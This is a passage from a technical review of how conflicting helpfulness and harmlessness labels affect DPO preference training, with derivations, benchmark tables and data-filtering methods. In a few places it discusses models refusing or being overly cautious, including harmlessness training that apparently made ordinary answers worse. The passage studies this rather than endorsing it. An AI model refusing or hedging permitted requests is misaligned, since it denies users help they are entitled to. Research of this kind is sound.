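Many researchers think helpfulness and harmlessness are inherently opposed, at least for some requests. The *PKU-SafeRLHF* guidelines tell annotators that safety often conflicts with accuracy, information and instruction-following, especially when the question is unsafe. Their example is a request for bomb-making instructions, where an answer that does better on those criteria is more dangerous. Better annotators or responses seem unlikely to remove that conflict. The noise estimate above also fits this view, since errors alone wouldn't push the conflict rate past 50%.

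Other evidence for an inherent conflict is weaker than it looks. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's chat models, plots scores from separate helpfulness and safety reward models. It presents safe responses that score low on helpfulness and unsafe ones that score high as evidence of tension. But some such responses would appear even if the two scores were unrelated, and a few points in the corners of a plot can't show that they are more common than chance would predict.

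A similar plot in *BeaverTails*, by contrast, shows no significant correlation between helpfulness scores and the safety label, so unsafe responses weren't generally more helpful. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of preference data, ran a classifier on the safe BeaverTails conversations and found unhelpful outputs in 19% of them. Going by the classifier, most safe responses were not empty refusals.

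The alternative view is that conflicts come from weak responses and vague guidelines. The *BeaverTails* responses were weak. Alpaca-7B wrote them at a high temperature, which makes output more random. *PKU-SafeRLHF* reports 32% less garbled or unclear text than *BeaverTails*, which implies that *BeaverTails* annotators had to rank a fair amount of text that made little sense. Annotators can't meaningfully label which of two such responses is more helpful.

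Better models also seem easier to judge. *BeaverTails* compared three evaluators on responses to 140 red-team prompts, and the evaluators disagreed more about the two Alpaca models than about Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, which gave safer answers. This is partly because evaluators have little to disagree about when nearly every response is safe. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), human reviewers rated models trained to give safe but useful answers as both safer and more helpful than models trained to refuse, so at least some of the apparent trade-off between safety and helpfulness came from the way models refused.

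The guidelines were also vague in places. *PKU-SafeRLHF* gives annotators an example in which a user asks how to capture a Florida panther. One response describes tranquillisers, and the other warns that the species is endangered and suggests supporting conservation. The guidelines treat the second response as correct. In the bomb example, however, full instructions score perfectly on everything except safety. An annotator who follows the panther example would rate the lawyer's-advice response to the bribery question as more helpful, while one who follows the bomb example would rate it as less helpful. Whether the pair's labels conflict would then depend on which example the annotator remembered.

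Disagreements are probably real trade-offs on some prompts and annotation errors on others. Requests for bomb instructions involve a real trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness that relabelling can't remove. But there is little evidence that the two are opposed across a whole dataset, because the conflict rate is only slightly above 50% and depends on weak models, hard rankings and unclear rules. Conflicts over verbosity or format seem better explained by differences in taste than by errors or a clash of values.

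## What does a conflicting pair do during offline training?

Only the labels enter the DPO loss, so a real trade-off and an annotation error have the same effect on the model. A short calculation for a single pair gives this effect and helps explain several experiments that seem to contradict each other.

### One pair with two opposed labels

Take responses A and B to the cleaning question, where A wins on helpfulness and B on harmlessness. Give helpfulness an attribute weight of $w$ and harmlessness a weight of $1-w$. As in the first section, $z$ measures how far training has moved the model toward A and away from B. The weighted sum of the two DPO losses is

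$$L(z) = -w\log\sigma(z) - (1-w)\log\sigma(-z)$$

The helpfulness loss has slope $\sigma(z)-1$, which is always negative, so it pushes $z$ up. The harmlessness loss has slope $\sigma(z)$, which is always positive, so it pushes $z$ down. Adding them with their weights gives

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = w\big(\sigma(z)-1\big) + (1-w)\,\sigma(z) = \sigma(z) - w$$

The slope is zero when $\sigma(z) = w$, which means $z = \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$. The last column of the table shows how much the odds of writing A rather than B change at that point, relative to the reference model, for $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier example.

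| Weight on helpfulness | Best $z$ | Change in the odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | About 58 times higher |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | About a million times higher |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | About 3.5 billion times higher |
| 1 (or both labels favour A) | No limit | No limit |

The factors are so large because $z$ is $\beta$ times the change in the log-probability gap between A and B. For $z$ to reach 1.39, the gap must change by about 14, for example if A's log-probability rises by 7 and B's falls by 7. Spread over a hundred words or more, this is a modest change to each word.

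A consistent pair, whose labels all favour A, has slope $\sigma(z)-1$, which never reaches zero. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves more generally that if no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameters, every minimum of the DPO loss has $z$ at infinity, for any $\beta$. In practice, the slope shrinks in size as $z$ grows, falling to about a tenth of its starting size at $z = 3$, and training usually ends long before $z$ becomes extreme.

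With equal weights, a conflicting pair pulls $z$ toward 0, its starting value. The pair therefore contributes nothing to the first training step, but deleting it would remove its pull in later steps. If other pairs have moved $z$ to 2, the slope is 0.38, so the conflicting pair pulls $z$ back about three quarters as strongly as a consistent pair pushes it at the start.

Holding $z$ at 0 also fixes only the ratio of A's probability to B's, so both probabilities could fall by the same factor. DPO sometimes lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) links this problem to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model.

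Li and colleagues describe the two losses on a conflicting pair as exact opposites, $\mathcal{L}_1 = -\mathcal{L}_2$. This is inexact, because both losses are always positive. At $z = 0$ each is 0.69, so they add to 1.39. Their slopes do cancel there if the weights are equal, which is probably what Li and colleagues had in mind. The difference matters when the weights are unequal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the pair pushes $z$ toward $z = 1.39$ from either side. If the losses were opposites, the same weights would leave 0.6 times the helpfulness loss, and the pair would push $z$ up forever, like a weaker consistent pair.

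The calculation also predicts that changing the weights should move the model back and forth on conflicting pairs. Chen and colleagues saw something like this on a dataset of Reddit summaries, where 60% of 92,858 pairs conflict between quality and brevity. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in either direction, the weighted DPO loss generally improved the attribute with the larger weight at the expense of the other. (Their own method corrects the gradients to avoid this.)

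### Why does the majority win by more than its share?

The same formula applies when people disagree about one attribute. If 80% of annotators prefer A and 20% prefer B, training on all their labels is the same as training with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The best $z$ is again 1.39, so $\sigma(z)$ is 0.8, which matches the annotators' split. But at $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the model writing A rather than B rise by a factor of about a million, so the 20% who prefer B will almost never see their response.

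Yao, Cai and colleagues observed this skew toward majority preferences in *No Preference Left Behind* (2024). They built preference pairs from opinion polls in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. The chosen responses expressed each opinion as often as people in that country held it, and the rejected responses expressed opinions picked at random. They then trained two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, first by imitation and then with DPO. During DPO, the reward margin (the same quantity as $z$) rose on pairs whose chosen response expressed the most common opinion. On pairs whose chosen response expressed the least common one, it stayed negative and kept falling.

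The study also measured the distance between the opinions a model gave and the poll results, where 0 means a perfect match. For the American polls, DPO raised the distance from 0.261 to 0.385 in GPT-2 Large and from 0.122 to 0.352 in Pythia. DPO also raised the distance for both models on the other two countries' polls.

Yao and colleagues attribute this to opposed loss terms cancelling out. The one-pair formula suggests more specifically that DPO applies the majority's lead a second time to a model that already roughly reflects it. In one of their poll questions, about the European Union's response to climate change, 56% of people answered "somewhat good" and 8% "very bad", a ratio of 7 to 1. After imitation training, the model should already give the two answers in roughly that ratio. The labels in the pairs also favour the common answer 7 to 1, so DPO multiplies the existing odds by $7^{1/\beta}$.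 The result is 49 to 1 with $\beta = 1$ and about two billion to one with $\beta = 0.1$.

Group distributional preference optimization addresses this by training the model to state an opinion first, in proportion to the polls, and then write a response that fits it. The preference pairs include the stated opinion in the prompt, so two opposed labels no longer apply to the same input. This lowered the distance to 0.188 and 0.068 on the American polls.

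When the reference model has no strong preference between the responses in a conflicting pair, training with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness produces a model that picks the more helpful response nearly always, rather than 80% of the time.

### How do other pairs change the picture?

The one-pair calculation assumes that training can set each $z$ separately. That fails when a response appears in more than one pair, which is common in BeaverTails because it has about six responses per prompt. Suppose the dataset contains A–B, with equal weights on the opposed labels, and A–D, in which A beats the bleach-and-vinegar response D on both attributes. The A–D pair pushes A up relative to D, and the A–B pair keeps A and B in their original balance. So B also rises relative to D, even though the dataset has no B–D pair. Because the conflicting pair has equal weights, any change that other pairs make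 to A carries over to B.

With many responses per prompt, the best $z$ values no longer have a simple formula like $\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO's solution is then defined only by the condition that all the pushes balance. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, with enough data from annotators who disagree, DPO ranks responses by Borda count, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative from the dataset. Adding or removing other responses can therefore change whether A ranks above B, even if the labels on A and B stay the same.

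Pairs also affect each other when they share no text, because they all adjust the same model weights. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this with single training steps. One step on one pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and barely changed unrelated responses. But it also made responses similar in meaning to the chosen one more likely, and with many pairs these side effects interfered with each other. If a dataset has hundreds of questions about household chemicals where both attributes favour a clear warning, training on them may make B more or less likely regardless of how A and B were labelled.

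Researchers often look for conflict between attributes by comparing gradients, the directions in which each attribute's loss would move the model's weights. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. On a single pair, both losses depend on the weights only through $z$, so the cosine is exactly −1 if the labels conflict and 1 if they agree.

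Suppose a share $c$ of the pairs in a dataset conflict, and each pair affects the weights equally strongly and in its own unrelated direction. Then at the start of training, the cosine between the two attributes' total gradients is $(1-c) - c = 1-2c$. This equals the correlation between the labels, which is about −0.08 in PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. One would therefore expect a cosine near zero even when half of all pairs are in complete conflict.

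### What if each attribute has its own model?

One way to avoid opposed labels is to train a separate model with DPO on each attribute, then average the models' weights in proportion to the attribute weights. Li and colleagues call this DPO soups. The labels don't conflict during training because each model is trained on only one label per pair. Both models move without limit, the helpfulness model toward A and the harmlessness model toward B.

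The conflict returns when the models are merged. If the merged model behaves roughly like an average of the two, its $z$ is about

$$z_{\text{merged}} \approx w\,z_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,z_{\text{harm}}$$

If the helpfulness model reached a margin of +3 on the A–B pair and the other model reached −3, merging them with equal weights gives a margin of 0, and a helpfulness weight of 0.8 gives 1.8. On a consistent pair where both reached +3, the merged model stays at +3 for every weight. This closely resembles training on the weighted loss, except that the result depends on how far each model moved before training ended. Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF and got an average margin of 14.07 on harmlessness pairs and 0.62 on helpfulness pairs. If a conflicting pair had those values, helpfulness would need a weight of about 0.96 to bring the merged margin to 0.

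Averaging weights is also only approximately right. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) proves that merging weights is not guaranteed in general to reach the best trade-off. In one counterexample, flipping the signs of two sets of weights in a model's last attention layer leaves its outputs unchanged but makes the result of merging it with another model much worse. This problem is less likely when the models start from the same reference model and move only a little from it.

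The practical evidence is fairly encouraging. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained two copies of GPT-2 Medium on the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF and added their changes together:

| Training method | Helpfulness, separate | Helpfulness, merged | Harmlessness, separate | Harmlessness, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.668 | 0.641 | 0.645 | 0.619 |
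| Supervised fine-tuning (imitation) | 0.631 | 0.521 | 0.625 | 0.523 |

DPO lost only about 0.03 on each attribute. HH-RLHF has one label per pair, so this result shows that the same weights can hold two DPO models when no pair has opposed labels, but it doesn't show what happens when the same pair trains them in opposite directions.

A clear advantage of merging is that it can produce a range of trade-offs between attributes. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) did this by combining separately trained helpfulness and verbosity changes in different proportions, whereas each DPO run on mixed data gave only one trade-off.

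### Raising the conflict rate on purpose

In the most direct experiment on what conflicting pairs do, Li and colleagues drew equal-sized training subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted, and compared the Pareto fronts of the resulting models. The attributes were helpfulness and harmlessness from BeaverTails, and correctness and verbosity from HelpSteer. The researchers trained with DPO soups and with the method from *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, which trains a model on the first attribute and uses its scores to adjust the loss on the second. This adjustment weakens the update on pairs where the attributes disagree. Most runs started from Alpaca-7B, but they also ran DPO soups on BeaverTails starting from a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B.

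For each subset, they produced models at several attribute weights and scored their answers to held-out questions with published reward models. The fronts moved down steadily as the conflict rate rose, for both methods and both datasets. With DPO soups and 90% conflict, the front came close to the model before preference training. Helpfulness and harmlessness fell more than correctness and verbosity. LLaMA-2-7B scored better than Alpaca-7B overall but showed the same decline.

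However, lowering the conflict rate generally reduced steerability, which is how far the model's behaviour moves when the attribute weights change. Li and colleagues suspect that removing conflicts makes the data less versatile.

In the one-pair calculation, a consistent pair pushes the model in the same direction at every weight, so changing the weights only changes the effect of conflicting pairs. At 0% conflict, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels are the same on every pair, so the two models in a DPO soup train on identical data. Mixing them in different proportions should then make almost no difference.

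The calculation also predicts the falling fronts. With equal weights, a conflicting pair in a DPO soup roughly cancels out, and only consistent pairs improve both attributes. Going from 0% to 90% conflict in a subset of fixed size therefore cuts the number of useful pairs to a tenth. Because every subset had the same total size, the experiment doesn't show whether conflicting pairs do damage or only replace consistent ones. A useful control would train on the consistent tenth alone. If that model matched the one trained on the whole 90% subset, the conflicting pairs would neither help nor hurt.

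There are two other reasons for caution. The HelpSteer subsets must have been tiny, since Li and colleagues had only 970 training pairs to draw from. Consistent pairs may also differ from conflicting ones in other ways. A response that wins on both attributes is often better written, so training on the 0% subset may improve general quality more.

### Training on one attribute after another

Bhandari and colleagues measured the cross-attribute scores after the first stage of a longer experiment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on up to 9,000 pairs for one attribute, then trained it on the second, using the first-stage model as the new reference model. The table shows how the score on the first attribute changed, where 50% again means no change from the untrained model.

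| Dataset | First attribute | Second attribute | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% |
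| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction-following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The model kept its harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF after helpfulness training, which looks surprising because Li and colleagues present the dataset as strongly conflicting. Harmlessness training after helpfulness training, however, lowered helpfulness by almost ten points. The average helpfulness margin nearly doubled in that run, from 0.62 to 1.23, so the margins of some pairs rose a lot while those of many others fell. With the same training order on HH-RLHF, the largest losses were on the pairs where the model had been most confident.

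Bhandari and colleagues also measured gradients during the second stage and found them almost unrelated to those of the first attribute, with average cosines between −0.007 and +0.028. They conclude that direct opposition between attributes probably isn't the main cause of forgetting, and suggest gradual drift or differences in the strength of the two signals instead. They call this evidence suggestive because they compared gradients only on a fixed batch of pairs and only for the roughly 1% of parameters they trained.

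The near-zero cosine is also weak evidence because the cosine was near zero on UltraFeedback too, where training on either attribute clearly improved the other. Since the cosine is about the same for helpful transfer and for forgetting, we can't infer much about either from it.

Other studies get quite different cosines. *MAPES* (2026) measured gradients for four attributes on Qwen2.5-7B before training and found an average cosine of +0.51. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) found consistently negative cosines between a user's task and safety training when a quarter of the task data was harmful. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures conflict separately for each attention head, a small component of the model, because a single overall cosine can average away opposition in a few heads.

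Even a reliable gradient cosine may not predict the trade-off. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026) removed all gradient conflict between two tasks in a model that handles both images and text. The joint score changed by 0.002, far less than the variation between repeated runs. The conflict was tiny initially, so the result may not apply to strongly opposed labels.

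### Can both results be right?

The two experiments probably don't contradict each other, because Bhandari and colleagues found no pairs with exactly reversed labels in any of their four settings, whereas Li and colleagues made as many as 90% of their pairs conflict. The lack of reversed pairs is unexpected for PKU-SafeRLHF, where annotators labelled the same pairs on both attributes. Perhaps the training sets for the two attributes contain mostly different pairs.

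If the labels had been reversed on the same pairs, sequential training should have caused a lot of forgetting. Suppose stage 1 uses the helpfulness label and moves the pair A–B to $z = 2$. Stage 2 resets the reference model and uses only the harmlessness label, so nothing in the loss pulls the model back toward A. If stage 2 moves the pair by −3, the total is −1 and the model leans toward B. Weighted training would settle at a compromise, but sequential training tends to favour whichever label comes last.

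The size and number of conflicts matter as well as their presence. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, study DPO on one preference label when each response also has a separate score, such as its length or safety. Pairs whose chosen response has the worse score push the model toward worse scores, and the remaining pairs push it back. They estimate the balance before training as

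$$\rho = \frac{\text{total score gap over matching pairs}}{\text{total score gap over conflicting pairs}}$$

If $\rho$ is at least 1, the matching pairs should be able to offset the conflicting ones. If it is 0.71, the conflicting pairs should get at most 71% of their normal weight.

In HelpSteer2, the more helpful response was the longer one in 57% of pairs. Liu and Yan trained models with five different weights on the conflicting pairs and measured the expected length of the preferred response in each pair. Removing the conflicting pairs lowered the expected length by 46 characters, and keeping them at full weight raised it by 20. The length would stay the same at a weight of about 0.76, close to the estimated weight. The estimates for four other datasets also gave the right direction, although one missed the weight at which the length stays the same by 0.30.

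On PKU-SafeRLHF, Liu and Yan found that the more helpful response had the worse safety score in only 2.5% of pairs, and that helpfulness training slightly improved safety at every weight they used. This is consistent with what Bhandari and colleagues saw. The 2.5% figure is far below the 53.83% conflict rate in the 10,000-pair release. The gap may partly be because Liu and Yan count ties on the safety score as matches, and their 73,907 pairs may also differ a lot from the earlier ones. Bhandari and colleagues also note that the more helpful responses in their PKU-SafeRLHF data were mostly benign, so helpfulness training on such data should do little to make the model less safe.

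The starting models differ too, since Llama was already cautious and Alpaca-7B often gave harmful answers. Bhandari and colleagues also scored fixed pairs, whereas Li and colleagues scored newly written answers. A model can keep favoring the safer of two given responses and still write something different when it answers on its own.

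## What is gained and lost by discarding conflicting pairs?

Discarding conflicting pairs is the simplest way to handle them, and it means the trainer doesn't have to choose attribute weights. The usual rule is Pareto-dominance filtering, which keeps a pair only if the chosen response wins on every attribute. Among the four answers to the cleaning question, this rule drops only the pair A–B.

The strict filter requires reward consistency, while the weak filter requires only Pareto dominance, which allows ties. On coarse rating scales, this choice greatly affects how much data remains. The table shows the share of pairs that would remain if the attributes were unrelated and the trainer treated whichever response wins as the chosen one.

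| Attributes | No ties | Each attribute ties half the time, weak filter | Each attribute ties half the time, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 63% | 13% |
| 3 | 25% | 59% | 3% |
| 5 | 6% | 41% | 0.2% |

HelpSteer's attributes mostly agree, so a weak filter on all five would remove about 18% of pairs, based on the conflict rate from Li and colleagues. A strict filter would remove far more, since one tied attribute is enough to exclude a pair.

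A trainer who includes verbosity also has to decide whether longer or shorter counts as better. Based on the conflict rates from Tsoi and Dönmez, counting longer as better keeps more of the HelpSteer pairs. But the chosen response is then the longer one in every remaining pair, so the model would learn to write at length as well as to be helpful.

### Filling in missing scores

When annotators labelled only one attribute, the trainer needs reward models for the others. Xu and colleagues used DPO to get these scores without training a separate reward model. They trained a model with DPO on harmlessness pairs, then measured how far that training had moved the model toward each response in the helpfulness data. From these measurements they computed $z$ for every helpfulness pair and kept the pair if $z$ was above 0. They suggest, however, that such implicit scores may generalise less well than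 those of a model trained for scoring.

The accuracy of these scores limits how well the filter works. If half of all helpfulness pairs truly conflict with harmlessness, and the harmlessness scorer orders 70% of pairs correctly, the filter keeps half the data, and 30% of the pairs it keeps still conflict.

Training a separate scorer for each attribute is probably safer than training one for all of them. Tanwar and Atanasova found that mixed reward models often do worse than single-attribute ones, and Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *Probing Preference Representations* that reward models struggle to capture preferences on several attributes at once. Tsoi and Dönmez could predict which attributes conflict from measurements taken before training, but only when people had labelled the data. With language-model labels, the predictions failed because response length and repetition distorted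 the reward models' scores.

### The reward consistency lemma

Xu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to prefer consistent pairs. They analyse methods such as the one from *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, which adjusts one attribute's loss with scores for another. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the attribute weights, and let $m$ be the chosen response's lead on attribute 2, which is negative if it trails. The loss for a pair labelled on attribute 1 is

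$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{z - w_2\, m}{w_1}\right)$$

This loss always pushes $z$ up, toward the response that wins on attribute 1. The lead $m$ changes only the strength of the push. At $z = 0$ with equal weights, the strength is proportional to $\sigma(m)$, which is 0.73 when the chosen response leads by 1 on attribute 2, 0.5 when it ties, and 0.27 when it trails by 1.

The lemma expresses this in terms of gradients. Let $G_1$ be the gradient from attribute 1 alone and $\Delta G_2$ the change from adding attribute 2. Then $G_1 \cdot \Delta G_2 \geq 0$ if and only if the pair is reward-consistent. So adding the second attribute strengthens the update on a consistent pair and weakens it on a conflicting one.

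The lemma fits the weak filter better than the strict one. If the two responses tie on attribute 2, $\Delta G_2$ is zero, so the inequality holds even though the pair fails the strict test.

The lemma covers only one pair at a time, so training on a consistent pair could still make the model less safe on other prompts. It also applies only to losses that include $m$. Ordinary DPO doesn't include it, and Xu and colleagues seem to have used ordinary DPO in the experiment they present as support. The case for filtering therefore depends on the experimental results.

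### Filtering after harmlessness training

Xu and colleagues started from a Llama 3 model that had learned to follow instructions but had no preference training. They trained it with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K for harmlessness, then trained three copies of the result on helpfulness data, one on all the pairs, one on only the inconsistent pairs, and one on only the consistent pairs. The harmless rate is the share of answers to harmful requests that a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged harmless. The helpful win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers on AlpacaEval to the starting model's.

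| Model | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.73 | 50.00 |
| After harmlessness training | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| Then all helpfulness pairs | 56.53 | 72.29 |
| Then inconsistent pairs only | 43.12 | 74.12 |
| Then consistent pairs only | 90.96 | 43.35 |

Training on only the consistent pairs preserved the earlier gain in harmlessness, as the filter was meant to do. Training on all the pairs undid most of that gain, and training on only the inconsistent pairs undid all of it.

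Training on only the consistent pairs gave about a fifth of the helpfulness gain from the full data, and the resulting model lost to the model before preference training more often than it won. Training on the inconsistent pairs gave the largest helpfulness gain of all. Xu and colleagues suggest that the filter removes useful information about helpfulness and leaves less data to train on. Training on a random subset the same size as the consistent pairs would help separate these two explanations.

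Another possible reason is that the filter would tend to remove the pairs that could correct any bad habits the model learned in harmlessness training. That training had lowered the win rate from 50 to 35.90, so the model had probably picked up some habits that make ordinary answers worse, such as excessive caution. The filter keeps a pair only if harmlessness training had already moved the model toward the chosen response.

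In a weighted average of the harmless rate and the win rate, the filtered model scores higher than the one trained on all the pairs unless helpfulness gets more than about 54% of the weight. In the main results, Xu and colleagues used a simpler method, merging the harmlessness pairs with the UltraFeedback helpfulness pairs and training on the combined set. This gave a harmless rate of 76.53 and a win rate of 63.72, a better average than either the filtered or the unfiltered model for any helpfulness weight between about 41% and 70%.

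It is also a little unclear which data the filter experiment used. The appendix names HelpSteer2 as the helpfulness set but cites the UltraFeedback paper for it. The scores for the full data match the UltraFeedback scores in the main results exactly (HelpSteer2 gave 71.24 and 60.24), so the experiment probably used UltraFeedback. If so, it filtered a dataset with few harmful requests, where a harmlessness score often has little to measure.

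### Preference divergence

Zhang and colleagues rank pairs by how much the attributes agree and keep the top of the list, instead of testing each pair for a conflict. Their starting point is a dataset in which each pair has a label for one attribute $k$ out of $\kappa$ attributes. They want the model to maximise the average of all the attributes' rewards, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. Solving for the reward on attribute $k$, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the loss

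$$-\log\sigma(\kappa z + d), \qquad d = -\sum_{k' \neq k} m_{k'}$$

where $m_{k'}$ is the chosen response's lead on another attribute $k'$. Zhang and colleagues call $d$ the preference divergence. It is positive when the other attributes, taken together, favour the rejected response, and negative when they favour the chosen one. This turns out to be the loss from the previous method with equal attribute weights: with two attributes and weights of one half, both reduce to $-\log\sigma(2z - m)$.

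A positive $d$ weakens a pair's effect on training, as a negative $m$ did before. Zhang and colleagues could train with this loss directly, but errors in the estimated rewards would then affect every update, and some training time would still go to pairs with little value. Instead, they use $d$ only to select data, keeping the pairs with the most negative $d$, up to a fixed share of the dataset, and training on them with ordinary DPO.

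This differs from Pareto-dominance filtering because $d$ is a sum. Suppose a pair's label comes from helpfulness, and the chosen response leads by 1 on both honesty and truthfulness but trails by 0.2 on instruction-following. Then $d$ is −1.8 and the pair will probably be kept, despite the conflict. If the chosen response instead leads by 0.3 on both honesty and truthfulness but trails by 0.8 on instruction-following, $d$ is +0.2 and the pair will probably be discarded, although three of the four attributes favour the chosen response.

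Zhang and colleagues prove that picking the most negative $d$ minimises both an upper and a lower bound on the multi-attribute loss. That is weaker than minimising the loss itself. The proof for the upper bound also needs the trained model to favour the chosen response on every selected pair. The proof for the lower bound needs a gap between $c_2$, a ceiling on $z$ for the selected pairs, and $c_0$, a ceiling on the average $z$ for the rest:

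$$\frac{2(\kappa-1)}{\kappa}\,r \leq c_2 - c_0$$

Here $r$ is the largest possible reward. With four attributes, the gap must be at least 1.5 times the full reward range. A large enough ceiling $c_2$ always satisfies this, but raising $c_2$ makes the bound less informative.

To estimate $d$, Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 30% of the data to score responses. The same model scored all four attributes, with a different system prompt for each. To correct for length, they sampled its training pairs so that the chosen response was less often the longer one. At a temperature of 1, this changes a 70/30 split between longer and shorter chosen responses to about 60/40. They also subtracted a penalty proportional to the length difference from the gap between the two scores.

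The penalty may have less effect than it appears to. Zhang and colleagues subtract it both when they train the scorer and when they use it, so a flexible enough scorer could learn to add the same amount back. The balanced sampling may account for most of the correction.

### Results on UltraFeedback

The method was tested by training Llama-3.1-8B on versions of UltraFeedback with 30%, 20% and 10% conflict. The table shows results for the 30% version. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, and its length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges who favour long answers.

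| Training data | Share of pairs used | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 0% | 7.08 | 14.00 |
| All pairs, one attribute's label each | 100% | 13.40 | 16.44 |
| All pairs, relabelled by overall score | 100% | 14.35 | 19.96 |
| All pairs, relabelled by attribute mean | 100% | 16.63 | 22.21 |
| All pairs, with the multi-attribute loss | 100% | 15.43 | 20.99 |
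| Random pairs | 30% | 13.17 | 18.82 |
| Pairs with middling divergence | 30% | 18.67 | 21.70 |
| Pairs with most consensus | 30% | 20.40 | 24.71 |
| Pairs with most conflict | 30% | 6.02 | 12.50 |

Li and colleagues' experiment in the previous section left open whether conflicting pairs harm training or simply add nothing. These results suggest that they do harm, at least on this data. Adding the other 70% of pairs to the best 30% lowered the win rate from 20.40 to 13.40. A random 30% did about as well as the whole set, so losing data was not a problem in itself. The selected pairs also beat the more resource-intensive relabelling by the attribute mean. Including training the scorer and selecting the data, the method took 18.6 GPU hours, compared with 33.6 for DPO on all the pairs.

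However, conflict seems to explain only part of the gain. Training on the selected pairs beat training on the full data by 7.0 points in the version with 30% conflict, and still by 5.8 points in the version with 10%. In the low-conflict version, training on the worst 30% of pairs gave a win rate of 6.66, again no better than skipping preference training, although at most a third of those pairs could be conflicting by the paper's definition. Preference divergence therefore probably works as a general quality score that also removes pairs whose chosen response is barely better than the rejected one.

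The ablations support this reading. Zhang and colleagues trained a single scorer on all the labels as if they came from one attribute, treating conflicts as noise. Selecting with that scorer gave a win rate of 18.23 at 30% conflict, against 20.40 for the full method, and 19.51 at 20% conflict, against 19.48. Dropping the length correction gave 19.69 at 30% conflict, which is close enough to the full method's rate for the difference to be noise. The full method had a clear lead on the length-controlled win rate, with 24.71 against 21.76 for the single scorer and 22.05 without the length correction. It also produced shorter answers, averaging 1,631 in length against 1,763 and 1,811 respectively.

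Zhang and colleagues also had another language model, Qwen2-Max, compare each model's answers with those of the model trained on overall scores. A score of 1.00 means an even result. At 30% conflict, models trained on the selected pairs scored 1.05 with a tenth of the data and 1.21 with 30%, but keeping half the data raised the score only to 1.23. With half the data, selection without the length correction scored higher (1.29), which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the judge rewarding long answers.

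These results look much better for filtering than those from Xu and colleagues, and the difference probably comes from the attributes. UltraFeedback's four attributes are all close to general answer quality, and the judges reward something close to it too. A pair on which the attributes agree usually has a clearly better answer. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the filter required agreement with harmlessness, which a judge of ordinary chat answers doesn't reward. Zhang and colleagues also didn't report separate scores for the four attributes, so a loss on one could go unnoticed.

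### What the filter removes

How much data a filter removes depends on how many responses each prompt has. With two responses, dropping the pair drops the prompt. With more, a response that conflicts with one alternative may still dominate another, as A does with D in the cleaning example. If two attributes rank $n$ responses independently and without ties, the probability that every pair conflicts is $1/n!$, because one ranking must be the exact reverse of the other. That is one half for two responses, one in 24 for four, and one in 720 for the six or so responses per prompt in BeaverTails. It therefore makes sense to filter pairs rather than whole responses.

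A reinforcement learning study gives some evidence for this. In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools and examined a filter that discards any response scoring above its group's average on one reward and below it on another. With two rewards, 88% of the discarded responses dominated, or were dominated by, at least one other response in the group (ties allowed), and 23% matched the correct tool call exactly. The filter's decisions also depended on the other responses in the group, and 16% of decisions changed when the group grew from 4 to 64 responses. A pairwise test avoids this problem because it uses only the two responses' own scores.

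The conflicting pairs themselves can also be useful. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trains only on pairs whose helpfulness and honesty labels disagree, which is the part of the data a filter would delete. The experiment compares ordinary DPO with a model that shares most of its weights but has a separate output head for each attribute:

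| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| Separate heads, helpfulness head | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| Separate heads, honesty head | 0.605 | 0.360 |

Ordinary DPO did serious harm, so a trainer who plans to use it has good reason to discard these pairs. The collapse was worse than cancellation would predict, perhaps because training lowered the probability of both responses and made worse text more likely. But both heads improved on both attributes, so the pairs contained useful information.

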